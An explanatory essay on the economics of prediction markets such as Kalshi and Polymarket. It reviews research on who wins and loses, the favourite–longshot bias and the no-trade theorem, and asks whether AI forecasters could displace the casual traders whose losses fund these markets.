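# Could automated forecasters crowd out the human traders who fund prediction markets?

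## How a prediction market works and why someone has to lose

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade claims about future events. The claim is usually an event contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, classes event contracts as derivatives, according to *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a memo from the law firm Dechert. If traders pay 60 cents for a contract, the price serves as a public estimate that the event has about a 60% chance of happening. Such estimates can also help people who never trade, for example by helping them decide what to do about next month's inflation or a coming storm.

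*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that an early market at the University of Iowa predicted the vote shares in the 1988 presidential election better than the polls did. The CFTC licensed a startup called Kalshi in November 2020, with no limit on stakes. Kalshi opened in 2021 and added sports in early 2025. Its best-known rival, Polymarket, began as a cryptocurrency platform and now also has a US exchange.

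Judging price accuracy, meaning how close market prices come to the outcomes, requires many events, because a price of 60 cents may be exactly right for something that then doesn't happen. Bürgi and colleagues studied a sample of more than 46,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices predicted outcomes fairly well, and better as the close of trading approached.

### Makers, takers and the order book

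An exchange lets its members trade with each other, whereas a bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of every bet. According to Kalshi's help page *Who are you trading with?*, the other side of every trade is another member of the platform. One of those members is Kalshi's own trading arm. Members find each other through the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell a contract. The member who posts an offer is called the maker, and the member who accepts it is the taker.

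Bürgi and colleagues describe an order book from 7 May 2025 for a contract on whether monthly US inflation in April would exceed 0.3%. A trader could buy YES immediately for 32 cents, but only $33.60 worth was available at that price, and the next offer was 33 cents. A trader could buy NO immediately for 72 cents. That NO offer was another trader's bid of 28 cents for YES. The 28 cents from that trader and the 72 cents from the buyer of NO make up the dollar that one of them will collect.

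So the best price for buying YES was 32 cents and the best price for selling it was 28, a spread of 4 cents. Anyone who bought both YES and NO would have paid $1.04 for a guaranteed payout of $1.

A more patient trader could have posted a bid of 30 cents for YES, which would have brought the best NO price down to 70, and waited. Makers get better prices this way if somebody accepts, but they also run a risk that takers do not, because people who know more than they do can accept the offer. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, Kalshi listed a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity brothers bought NO, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026). YES fell from roughly 70 cents to 30, and in the end YES paid nothing. The fraternity brothers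 were informed traders, meaning that their estimate of the outcome was better than the market price. Research can give a trader the same advantage as inside knowledge. Economists call the maker's loss in such cases adverse selection, because informed traders accept an offer mainly when it is mispriced.

### One trade, both outcomes

Dechert uses the example of a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on a given day. Suppose a maker bids 40 cents for NO and a taker accepts by buying YES at 60 cents. Together they have put up a dollar. After that day, the exchange settles the contract by checking the result and paying the whole dollar to one of them. If more than 8 inches fell, the YES buyer gains 40 cents and the NO buyer loses 40. Otherwise, the NO buyer gains 60 cents and the YES buyer loses 60.

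Traders also pay fees. Kalshi's general formula for takers is 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars, according to the *Trading Fees* schedule it filed with the CFTC in 2022. Makers paid nothing at first but now pay on some markets, according to Kalshi's *Fees*. The maker formula that took effect in July 2025, reported in InGame's *Kalshi's Latest Fee Change May Mean Higher Costs For Sports Traders*, replaces 0.07 with 0.0175, a quarter of the taker's rate. Allium, a data provider, gives both formulas in its *Series Fee Changes* documentation and treats the maker fee as zero unless Kalshi has set one.

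At a price of 60 cents, P × (1 − P) is 0.24, so the taker owes 1.68 cents a contract and the maker 0.42. Kalshi rounds ordinary customers' balances to the cent, which distorts the fee on a single contract, so the sums are cleaner for a hundred:

| 100 contracts, after fees | It snows | It does not snow |
|---|---|---|
| YES buyer (taker, pays $60) | +$38.32 | −$61.68 |
| NO buyer (maker, pays $40) | −$40.42 | +$59.58 |
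| Both traders together | −$2.10 | −$2.10 |

Whether or not it snows, the two traders together lose $2.10 to fees, or 2.1 cents a contract. Where makers pay no fee, they lose 1.68 cents a contract. When both pay fees, both lose money on average if the true chance of snow is between 59.58% and 61.68%.

Fee rates vary, but one trader can still profit only if another loses. In August 2026 InGame reported that Kalshi would charge makers half the taker rate on parlays, bets that pay only if several predicted outcomes all occur. Under one version of Polymarket US's *Trading Fee Schedule*, takers pay 0.10% of the contract premium and makers receive a rebate at the same rate, so the money passes from one trader to another.

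Nor does selling early. Suppose that the forecast worsens and the YES buyer sells to a newcomer at 75 cents, for a gain of 15 cents. If it snows, the newcomer gains 25 and the original NO buyer loses 40. If it does not, the newcomer loses 75 and the NO buyer gains 60. Before fees the three results add up to zero either way, and they would for any number of traders and resales, because each resale only hands on a claim to a dollar that two people had already put up. For the market as a whole:

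winners' net gains = losers' net losses + money from outside − fees

The columnist Levine (2026), in *The Robots Make the Predictions*, traces investors' gains to two sources, economic growth and other people's losses, and notes that prediction markets lack the first. A company uses its shareholders' money to produce something and they own a share of the proceeds, so a hundred people who buy shares and never trade again can all grow richer. A hundred people who hold event contracts can all grow richer only if someone else loses money. *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) concludes that savers will stay away, especially because money tied up in a contract cannot be invested in shares in the meantime.

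Traders who lose money are not always worse off. A business that buys a contract as insurance against a hurricane expects to lose a little on average and gets protection in return. A fan who bets on a match gets a more exciting evening. Works in Progress makes the same point about foreign exchange, where one side's gain is also the other's loss but sophisticated firms trade enormous sums, largely because some of them need to hedge. People therefore have reasons to trade in a zero-sum market, but if some traders make a steady profit, others must keep losing money, whether out of error, for fun or for protection.

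### The argument in five premises

The worry that automated forecasters could undermine prediction markets is a worry about that supply. Laid out in full, it has five premises.

1. **Without subsidy, profits come from losses.** The arithmetic above settles this, and the only doubt concerns the condition. Some outside money does come in. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi Files a Deposit and Trading Rewards Programme Worth Up to $5,000*, describes a two-year scheme under which Kalshi can match customers' deposits and trading with bonus credits. Kalshi also rewards members who post offers that improve the order book, although Bartlett and O’Hara judge those payments negligible beside what takers overpay. And a bonus that Kalshi finances from fees only gives back to traders what traders had paid in.

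2. **The losers are mainly casual human takers.** Makers on Kalshi do earn better returns than takers, as Bürgi and colleagues found, and InGame reports that casual users overwhelmingly hold the YES side of parlays, which typically loses. How Gambling Works' *Kalshi’s Favorite Lie* connects this with impatience. Bettors do not like to wait, so somebody must already have posted a price for them; the newsletter dismisses as fiction the idea that an exchange living on fees has no need of losing customers. The weak point is the word "casual". Kalshi's trade records show which side was the taker but give no names, so anyone who says that the losers are hobbyists is partly inferring it.

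3. **Automated forecasters will take most of the winning side.** An automated forecaster is an AI system that estimates the probability of an event and may trade on the estimate. It is a narrower thing than a trading bot, which is any program that places orders automatically and may do no more than refresh a quote every second. There is plenty for such systems to take over. By an exchange estimate that Bartlett and O’Hara cite, large institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids on Kalshi, and more than 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals, for the rest.

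4. **The losers will then leave or stop losing.** This does not follow from the arrival of the machines. A dollar lost to a program is the same dollar as one lost to a person, and a bettor who accepts a posted price on an anonymous exchange has no easy way of knowing which it was. Something else has to change as well. Perhaps casual traders start to lose faster and give up, or perhaps they get hold of good forecasts themselves.

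5. **Without their losses nobody pays for information, and price accuracy falls.** Finding out the right price takes work. Works in Progress imagines a contract trading at 50 cents that a diligent trader knows to be worth 60. If the market is so thin that $100 of buying moves the price all the way to 60, the diligence earns a few dollars and a tax form. The essay compares a market without casual money to a poker table at which every other player is a champion: a good player would rather sit down with drunk tourists. The premise does assume that information stays expensive. If machines make research cheap enough, a much smaller reward might keep prices accurate.

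Works in Progress made much of this argument in 2024, before automated forecasters were a factor. It said prediction markets attracted too few gamblers because most questions of public interest resolve slowly and are not much fun to bet on. Kalshi has since drawn a great many sports bets that resolve within hours, so the objection no longer holds for sports. That is less reassuring for contracts on science or policy, which interest gamblers less even though outsiders may value their prices more.

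### Displacement, withdrawal and delegation

Machines "crowding out" people can mean three things, which have very different effects on funding. Funding here means the net losses and outside subsidies that pay the winning traders. In an invented example, casual traders lose $10 million in a year, including fees, and there is no subsidy. The exchange keeps $3 million in fees, and skilled human traders earn the other $7 million.

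Displacement happens when machines replace the skilled humans who used to win. Suppose automated forecasters now take $6 million of the $7 million that goes to the traders with the best estimates. The professionals earn less, but the casual traders still lose $10 million and the winners still receive $7 million, so funding is unchanged. Accuracy may well improve if the machines forecast better than the people they replaced, and a displaced professional who keeps trading and starts losing adds to the pot. Displacement can reduce funding only by reducing what the casual traders lose. If competing machines offer better prices and narrow the spread, casual traders lose less on average from the same bets and so contribute less.

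Withdrawal means that people who lose money quit the market or bet less. If casual traders bet half as much in total, losses fall to $5 million and fees to $1.5 million. That leaves $3.5 million for the winners, so the reward for being well informed is half what it was.

Delegation means that people stay in the market but let software trade for them. Its effect on the winners depends on how good the software is. A clumsy program that buys overpriced longshots loses money to the winners just as its owner did. Suppose instead that half the casual money moves to software that trades as often as its owners used to and breaks even after fees. Losses fall to $5 million while fees stay at $3 million, so the remaining winners share $2 million. They would have had more if the same people had left the market, because fees would have fallen too. Trading volume would not reveal the change, since the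 software trades as much as its owners did.

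## Who gains and who loses on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi's trade records give no names, so researchers can't follow any one trader, though they can calculate what makers as a group won from takers as a group. Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, which shows the addresses of the two accounts, or wallets, in each trade. Researchers can therefore add up a wallet's gains and losses over years, although one person may own several wallets and several people may share one. They can use both sets of records to partly test the first two premises: that winners' profits come from other traders' losses, and that casual human takers account for most of those losses.

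### The favourite–longshot bias

Racetrack bettors have long paid too much for outsiders. This is an example of the favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes are overpriced and likely ones underpriced. Earlier research found no such bias in the Iowa market, but Bürgi and colleagues found it on Kalshi.

Their data run from Kalshi's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They kept contracts that were open for at least a day and had at least $1,000 of trading. For each contract, they recorded the last price before closing and the last price on each of up to ten days before that. This gave 156,986 prices for YES, or 313,972 with the matching prices for NO. They then checked how often contracts at each price paid out.

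Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. The losses shrank as the price rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned small positive returns. The pricing errors, measured in percentage points, are smaller than the percentage losses. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, the price is only two percentage points too high, but the buyer loses 40% on average. A 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time is underpriced by three points and returns only about 3%.

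The average return across the whole sample was about −20% before fees, but this average counts every purchase equally, whatever it cost. Weighted by money, the return before fees is zero, as premise 1 requires, because one trader's loss is another's gain. Suppose one trader buys YES at 5 cents, another buys NO at 95 cents, and the event does not happen. The first loses 100% and the second gains 5.3%, so their average return is −47%, even though only 5 cents changed hands. Two-thirds of the prices in the sample were similarly extreme, at 10 cents or less or at 90 cents or more. The −20% average therefore shows which contracts are bad buys, but it is a poor measure of how much money passes from losers to winners.

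Makers, who post offers and wait, did better than takers, who accept them. Makers lost an average of 9.64% per contract and takers lost 31.46%. Only takers paid fees at the time. Part of the difference came from what each group bought. Makers made 43.5% of the purchases at 10 cents or less and 56.5% of those at 90 cents or more. Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but those who bought longshots still lost money.

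### Why takers do worse

Bürgi and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which traders disagree about the probability of an event. Each trader does whatever looks most profitable, weighing the certainty of accepting an existing offer against the chance of getting a better price by posting a new one.

The inflation contract from May 2025 shows how the choice works. YES cost 32 cents to buy at once, plus a fee of about 1.5 cents, and the best standing bid was 28 cents. Suppose that a bid at 28 has a 60% chance of finding a taker, the rate that the economists used in their main calculation. For a trader who puts the chance of high inflation at π cents on the dollar, the expected profits are:

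buying at once: π − 33.5

posting a bid: 0.6 × (π − 28)

Posting a bid and buying immediately are equally good for a trader who puts the chance of YES at about 42%. A trader who puts it at 35% would do better to post a bid, and one who puts it at 50% would do better to buy immediately. If the true chance is about 30%, the people who buy immediately are those who overestimate it most. The same holds for NO. Takers therefore lose to makers in this model even if the crowd is right on average, because the people with extreme opinions are unwilling to wait.

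Disagreement alone does not reproduce the Kalshi data. It implies that makers should profit at every price, and most on cheap contracts, but they lost money on those. The model must also assume that traders slightly overrate small chances. In Bürgi and colleagues' version, the average belief is 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so the average trader thinks an event with a 5% chance has about a 9% chance. This bias is enough to produce heavy losses on longshots for both makers and takers. Many combinations of disagreement and matching rates fitted the data almost equally well, but the bias had to be between about 6% and 12%.

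These errors are small, which matters for the argument about funding because it means traders can lose enough to steadily fund a market without a crowd of reckless gamblers.

### How buyers of YES pay for informed trading

Bartlett and O'Hara counted cents per contract to see how much money changes hands in 41.6 million Kalshi trades up to March 2026. They compared "single-name" contracts with broad ones. Single-name contracts depend on one person or company, such as whether a celebrity will attend the Super Bowl or an executive will use a certain word on an earnings call. Broad contracts depend on things like inflation, interest rates, share indices and the price of Bitcoin. The two groups make up about 16% of all trades on the exchange. The main sample excludes sports, politics and parlays.

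A few insiders may know the answer to a single-name question in advance, whereas nobody knows where the stock market will close tomorrow. Adverse selection should therefore hurt makers more on single-name contracts. Bartlett and O’Hara confirmed that an order of a given size moves the price more on those contracts, and that the price tends to stay where it has moved, both of which are signs of informed trading. Yet makers earned more than twice as much per contract there:

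| Makers' results, before fees | Single-name contracts | Broad contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average gain when they won | 16.34 cents | 24.21 cents |
| Average loss when they lost | 23.13 cents | 26.59 cents |
| Net profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |
| Total profit | $4.58 million | $32.20 million |

Makers on single-name contracts lost more on a losing trade than they gained on a winning one, so they would have lost 3.40 cents a contract if they had won only half the time. They actually won 63.4% of the time, which added 5.31 cents and left them with a profit of 1.91 cents a contract.

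The spread cannot explain this profit. A share dealer buys at one price, sells at a slightly higher one and tries to end with no position, so a trade with a better-informed customer usually costs the dealer a few cents. Makers in prediction markets mostly hold their contracts until the event is decided. Bartlett and O'Hara could check this on Polymarket, where makers held 92% of their positions to the end in markets decided by a single event. When makers hold to the end, an informed trader costs them the full difference between the price and the contract's final value of zero or a dollar. If a contract trades at 50 cents and one taker in five knows the outcome, a maker needs a markup of 10 cents over the fair price to break even. The actual markup was about 3 cents, which would cover losses to informed traders only if they made up no more than 6% of takers.

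Overpayment for YES covers the rest. Takers on single-name contracts bought YES 60.9% of the time, weighted by the number of contracts, but only 32.5% of contracts settled YES. Those priced in the forties settled YES 37% of the time. On average, YES was overpriced by 4.5 percentage points in single-name markets and 0.2 points in broad ones. This differs from the favourite–longshot bias because YES was too expensive at every price, including for favourites. An earlier paper by Jonathan Becker called the overpayment an "optimism tax" on Kalshi's takers. Bartlett and O'Hara also cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of more than 35,000 contracts on what people would say in public. YES bets priced at 50% won only about 40% of the time, and the average YES bettor lost roughly 11% of the stake.

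Sorting the trades by what the taker bought and how the contract settled shows where the makers' $4.58 million came from:

| Makers' profit on single-name contracts, $ million | Taker bought YES | Taker bought NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract settled NO | +18.22 | −11.97 | +6.25 |
| Contract settled YES | −8.31 | +6.65 | −1.66 |
| Total | +9.91 | −5.32 | +4.58 |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.) Takers who bought YES on these contracts lost $9.91 million in all. As a group, takers who bought NO gained $5.32 million of that before fees, and makers kept the smaller remainder. "Takers lose" therefore oversimplifies premise 2. On broad contracts, YES takers lost about $43.8 million. NO takers gained $11.6 million of that, and makers kept the rest. Some of the winning takers were informed traders. Others were lucky or did not share the general preference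 for YES, and the records don't show which were which.

The contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl shows how the subsidy works. Makers lost money to the fraternity brothers who bought NO, but they still finished $29,274 ahead because other takers bought 518,000 YES contracts at an average of 19 cents. Makers earned $1.18 million on a similar contract about the actor Mark Wahlberg, who also did not attend.

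The subsidy can also fail. In January 2026, Kalshi listed a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. An executive said "Warner Brothers" and YES rose to about 90 cents, but the rules required the exact phrase. Over the next 40 minutes, takers who understood this bought 210,000 NO contracts, and makers lost $85,407 during the call.

Bartlett and O'Hara leave out fees, which affect who receives the money that takers lose. Takers paid an average of 38.9 cents for a single-name contract and lost 1.91 cents of that to makers, or about 5% of their stake. On broad contracts, they lost under 2%. Kalshi's taker fee could be as high as 1.75 cents a contract, more than double what makers earned on broad contracts. Much of the money that takers lose may therefore go to the exchange instead of rewarding anyone for forecasting.

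### Why the overpricing lasts

If YES is overpriced, a trader could sell it on every single-name contract. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that taking only that half of the makers' trades would have earned $9.91 million, more than double the makers' actual total, but results would have varied over three times as much from market to market. Every market in the worst fifth settled YES. When news breaks that the event will happen, a trader who has sold YES can get out only at a price that already reflects the news. Makers who also bid for YES hold some cheap contracts that pay off in those cases. Kalshi also requires traders to put up their full possible loss in advance, so they cannot use borrowed money to enlarge a small advantage.

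Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the favourite–longshot bias survives for similar reasons. Buying contracts at 50 cents or more as a maker returned 2.6%, but with a standard deviation of 33%. The markets were also small. Even in the busiest tenth, the average contract drew only about $526,000 of trading over its life, and a professional investor buying a large amount would have had to pay higher prices.

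It is unclear whether these biases are fading. The favourite–longshot pattern was weaker in the first months of 2025 than in 2024, according to Bürgi and colleagues, but the taste for YES has grown stronger. Bartlett and O'Hara compared makers' win rate on single-name contracts with the rate expected if takers' choices were unrelated to the outcomes. The two rates were close until late 2024, but by early 2026 makers' actual win rate was 10 to 18 percentage points higher than expected. Makers' net profit still stayed between one and three cents a contract, because their losses to takers who chose correctly also grew.

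The single-name results do not generalize to the whole exchange. When Bartlett and O'Hara extended their price comparison to other subjects, they found that YES was overpriced by 3.1 points in entertainment but only 1.3 in sports and 1.1 in politics. They report that Becker found the strongest effects in sports and entertainment. The disagreement about sports matters because sports bets are the most likely source of casual money.

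### Who the makers are

Kalshi has a formal programme for market makers, firms that promise to keep posting offers to both buy and sell in return for lower fees and adjusted limits on their positions. The trading firm Susquehanna was reportedly the first to join. Citadel Securities, IMC and Hudson River Trading, three major share-trading firms, stayed out during the period that Bartlett and O'Hara studied, partly because they had no way to hedge the contracts. Most of the institutions that did enter came from sports betting.

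Some of the money that casual takers lose on Kalshi goes to other individuals rather than to professionals, because many makers there are small and some are private traders willing to wait for a better price. However, the estimate that large institutions account for only 5% of matched bids comes from Kalshi itself and measures trades rather than profits. An individual maker may also be using a trading bot rather than trading by hand.

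On Polymarket, a small minority of makers (wallets that post offers for others to accept) account for most of the volume traded on those offers. In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) counted 1.24 million addresses that had acted as makers between November 2022 and April 2026. The busiest 1%, about 12,000 addresses, accounted for 84.1% of the makers' trading volume.

### Where the profits go on Polymarket

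Profits are as lopsided as trading volume. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades, worth $67 billion, and found that the top 1% of profitable users collected 76.5% of all profits. In an earlier version, the top 1%'s share was 84%, and 70.8% of users were losing money overall, according to Edelstein (2026) in *Study*.

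Successful traders on Polymarket mostly acted as makers, using limit orders that name a price and wait, while unsuccessful traders mostly acted as takers, using market orders that accept the best price on offer. This agrees with the Kalshi results. It also reflects the same users' gains and losses over many trades, which Kalshi's anonymous records could not show.

Concentrated profits are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because people who stake far more than everyone else will collect a large share of the winnings even if they are only lucky. In Qin and Yang's count, the top 1% of taker addresses accounted for 69.7% of takers' volume. Repeated success by the same people is better evidence of skill. Akey and colleagues found that performance persisted only modestly from month to month, and they warn that even this may reflect who ends up in the sample rather than skill. Gómez-Cram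 and colleagues, however, identified a small set of persistently skilled traders on Polymarket.

Inside information is another possible source of profit. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts in detail and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners. It could still be common among other accounts, since an insider who makes one very good bet might not rank among the platform's top earners. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* reports disproportionate signs of insider trading in political contracts whose outcome a group of insiders decides, most clearly in those about military action. Bartlett and O'Hara cite work by Mitts and Ofir that flagged over 210,000 suspicious wallet-market pairs, with an estimated $143 million in anomalous profit.

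Insiders complicate the argument about funding because their trades push prices towards the truth even though they have no research to pay for. If they take a larger share of the losers' money, less remains for people who have to work out the answer.

Bloomberg separately grouped the wallets by how much they traded. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that high-volume accounts made a combined profit of $131 million, most of which went to 823 users who each made more than $100,000. Less active traders lost an equivalent amount, as they had to in a zero-sum market. Bloomberg also attributed 75% of trading volume to a small group of wallets that behaved like bots.

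About 100,000 Polymarket wallets lost at least $1,000 each, for a total of at least $100 million. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* contrasts Polymarket with ordinary bookmakers, which often restrict or ban customers who keep winning. Polymarket does not, so light traders there face opponents a bookmaker might have banned.

### How casual are the losers?

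Trade sizes and prices are consistent with casual betting. The median trade in the Kalshi data that Bürgi and colleagues collected was worth $35. Akey and colleagues, as quoted by BeInCrypto, report that the bottom 95% of Polymarket users placed 56% of their trades at prices below 10 cents or above 90, compared with 28% for the top 0.1% of earners. They caution against reading this as a difference in skill.

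But when Bürgi and colleagues sorted Kalshi contracts into fifths by average transaction size, they found the strongest favourite–longshot bias in the fifth with the largest trades. If the bias came mainly from people betting small amounts, we would expect the reverse.

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) provides more contrary evidence. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used the same Polymarket data as Akey and colleagues to test whether a recurring group of longshot buyers bears the losses. Each month they calculated the share of each wallet's spending over the previous six months that went on contracts below 10 cents. They adjusted this share for how much the wallet traded and in which subjects, and picked out the tenth of wallets with the highest adjusted shares. Then they tracked all wallets' purchases over the next month.

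The preference for longshots persisted. The selected tenth of wallets supplied 26.6% of the money spent on longshots in the following month, and 30.4% of those that researchers could classify again six months later were still in the top tenth. But their loss rate was 21.96%, close to the 20.33% for other longshot buyers, and they bore 22.6% of the gross losses, slightly less than their share of the spending. Most of the money lost on longshots came from wallets with no particular habit of buying them.

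Experience helped only somewhat. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided wallets into five groups by how long and how much they had traded, and all five lost money on longshots. The least experienced group lost 38% and the most experienced lost 22%. The most experienced group bought so many more longshots that it accounted for 58.2% of gross losses on those that the buyer had no record of reselling. Makers, who had posted an offer, lost 17.56% on the longshots they bought, and buyers who had accepted an offer lost 22.17%.

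These results are evidence against the idea that a small group of compulsive longshot buyers, or a stream of novices, funds everyone else's profits. They do not show that experienced wallets lose money overall, because the calculation values each purchase as if the buyer held the contract until it settled and leaves out the wallet's earnings at other prices. A profitable trader who quotes on both sides of many contracts will still buy some bad longshots.

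Longshots are also a small part of the market. In settled contracts, buyers spent $273.6 million on them, or 1.2% of the $22.49 billion total. At the average loss of 19.35%, they lost about $53 million over more than three years. The loss estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. Grouping related contracts, such as those on the different candidates in an election, and counting every group equally gives a profit of 4.1% on longshots. The bias was clearest in crypto and politics and absent in sports. Qin and Yang, who counted every trade equally, found a much milder bias than the one on Kalshi. In their data, contracts below 10 cents cost 5.2 cents on average and paid back about a quarter of a cent less.

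Contracts priced between 10 and 90 cents drew 55.8% of spending on Polymarket and had the largest pricing errors. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every contract equal weight, those bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out nearly six percentage points less often than their prices implied, a loss of roughly 15% of the buyer's stake. Those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out about seven points more often than their prices implied. If casual bettors do fund these markets, they probably do so mainly through bets on outcomes they consider fairly likely, and only to a small extent through long shots.

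## The no-trade theorem

If the casual bettors left, the skilled traders might stop betting against each other, even though they would still hold different opinions. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that, under four conditions, people gain nothing by trading on private information alone, because each person's willingness to bet is evidence to the other that the bet is a bad one.

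### The theorem and its proof

Milgrom and Stokey separate the outcome that decides the payments, θ, from the evidence about it, x. For the snow contract, θ is whether more than 8 inches fall, and x includes every forecast and reading that any trader might see. Each trader sees only part of x. The four conditions are:

1. Before the private evidence arrives, the traders have already made every deal on θ that would benefit some of them and harm none. Economists call this a Pareto-optimal allocation. Anyone who needed insurance against snow has already bought it.
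2. No trader likes risk for its own sake. Each one either dislikes it (risk-averse) or doesn't care about it (risk-neutral).
3. The traders agree on what the evidence means. Formally, they all assign the same probability p(x | θ) to seeing evidence x if the outcome is θ.
4. It is common knowledge that the proposed trade is feasible and that every trader likes it at least as much as not trading.

If all four conditions hold, every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If all the traders are also strictly risk-averse, they do not trade.

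Condition 3 allows two traders to start with different probabilities of snow, as long as they agree on how often a given forecast comes before snowy days and how often before dry ones. But under condition 1, they have already placed any bets that the initial difference made attractive.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Alice and Bob see snow falling from separate houses, both know that it is snowing, but Alice may not know that Bob knows. If they stand at the same window and see each other looking out, the snow is common knowledge between them.

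The proof considers every situation that is still possible given what is common knowledge. In all of them, each trader finds the trade at least as good as no trade, whatever their private evidence. The trade must therefore also look acceptable on average to a trader who knows only what is common knowledge. So the traders could have agreed in advance to make this trade if one of those situations arose. Because they interpret evidence in the same way and do not like risk, they could have written the agreement in terms of the outcome alone. If that agreement made even one trader better off, the starting allocation had left a beneficial deal unmade, which contradicts condition 1.

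### A bet at 50 cents

Suppose Alice and Bob both start by estimating a 50% chance of heavy snow. Each then consults a different weather model. Both models are right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Alice's model forecasts heavy snow, so she raises her estimate to 60%. Bob's model does not, so he lowers his to 40%. Alice considers bidding 50 cents for YES, which Bob could accept by buying NO for 50 cents.

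Each of them expects to gain 10 cents a contract. They cannot both be right.

Alice should work out what she would believe if Bob accepted. He would want NO only if his model had forecast no heavy snow. Out of 100 days, 50 have heavy snow, and on 12 of those (0.6 × 0.4 × 50) her model is right and his is wrong. On 12 of the other 50 days, her model is wrong and his is right. So when the models disagree in this way, heavy snow follows half the time. Her estimate should fall from 60% to 50%, and her expected gain is therefore zero.

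Bob can do the same sum when he sees her bid, because he can infer her model's forecast from it. His estimate rises from 40% to 50%. After Kalshi's general taker fee of 1.75 cents at this price, he would lose money on average, so he declines. Alice has to do her sum before she posts, since she can't take back a bid once somebody accepts it.

Changing the price would not make both of them willing to trade. If Alice bid 45 cents, Bob would have to pay 55 cents for a NO contract that he now values at 50. If she bid 55, she would pay more than she thinks her YES contract is worth.

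One step of reasoning is enough here, but other cases need several. Milgrom and Stokey give an example with five possible states of the evidence, retold here as a bet on snow. Alice and Bob each know only which group of states they are in:

| State | Chance of this state with snow | Chance of this state without snow | Alice knows it is | Bob knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
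| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose Alice and Bob can make a bet in which he pays her $1 if it snows and she pays him $1 if it does not. The true state is 3. Alice knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of snow at two-thirds. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance of snow at one-third, and both want to bet.

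Suppose Alice now considers whether she can learn anything from Bob's acceptance. He would put the chance of no snow at 67% in state 3 and 56% in state 4. Based on those estimates, he would accept in either state, so she learns nothing and still bets.

Alice also has to consider what Bob would infer from her acceptance. In state 5 she would know the state and refuse, because snow is unlikely. So if Bob knew that the state was 4 or 5 and she accepted, he would conclude that it was 4, where the chance of snow is 75%, and he should refuse. Alice can therefore conclude from his acceptance that the state is 3, where the chance of snow is exactly 50%. Bob reaches the same conclusion by starting from state 1. Neither expects to gain, so a small fee or a slight dislike of risk is enough to stop the bet.

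### Agreement and speculation

Milgrom and Stokey took their definition of common knowledge from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proves a theorem about opinions rather than bets. A prior is the probability someone assigns to an event before seeing any evidence. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence.

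In his example, two people know nothing about a coin's bias. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and the other tails, so they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, both revise to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but they can keep exchanging revised estimates until they agree.

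In Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, traders find no bet that both sides want, even though their estimates usually still differ after they receive private evidence. This is closer to what happens on an exchange than full agreement would be, since an order shows which side a trader prefers at a given price but not the trader's exact estimate.

Tirole's *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (1982) proves the version that best fits a prediction market. It assumes that traders' gains and losses add up to zero, nobody is hedging, and traders share a prior and draw correct inferences from the price. Under those assumptions, risk-averse traders do not trade, and risk-neutral traders may trade but expect no profit. This is because nobody takes part expecting a loss and the expected gains must add up to zero, so each trader's expected gain is zero.

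Tirole also found that in a market with a final date, the price equals what active traders expect the asset to pay, even if they can resell it before then. Every event contract has such a date, so rational traders still cannot expect to profit by buying an overpriced contract to resell for even more.

He listed four ways speculation can still occur. Some traders may enjoy risk, have different priors or need to hedge. Others, called noise traders, may be irrational or place orders regardless of price, and most later models rely on them.

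### Do automated forecasters meet the conditions?

Copies of one model come closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. Given the same evidence and instructions, they should produce nearly the same probability and have little reason to bet against each other. Even if one copy also has a private weather report, the copies interpret evidence in the same way, so condition 3 still holds and they should turn down each other's offers, as Alice and Bob did.

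*Why Common Priors* (Hanson 2001) supports treating copies of a model as having the same prior. Hanson showed that two people who reason correctly about probability must have the same prior if each thinks that the process that gave them their priors could just as easily have swapped them. Copies from a single training run fit this description well, but models from rival companies may not, since each company can believe that its own training works better.

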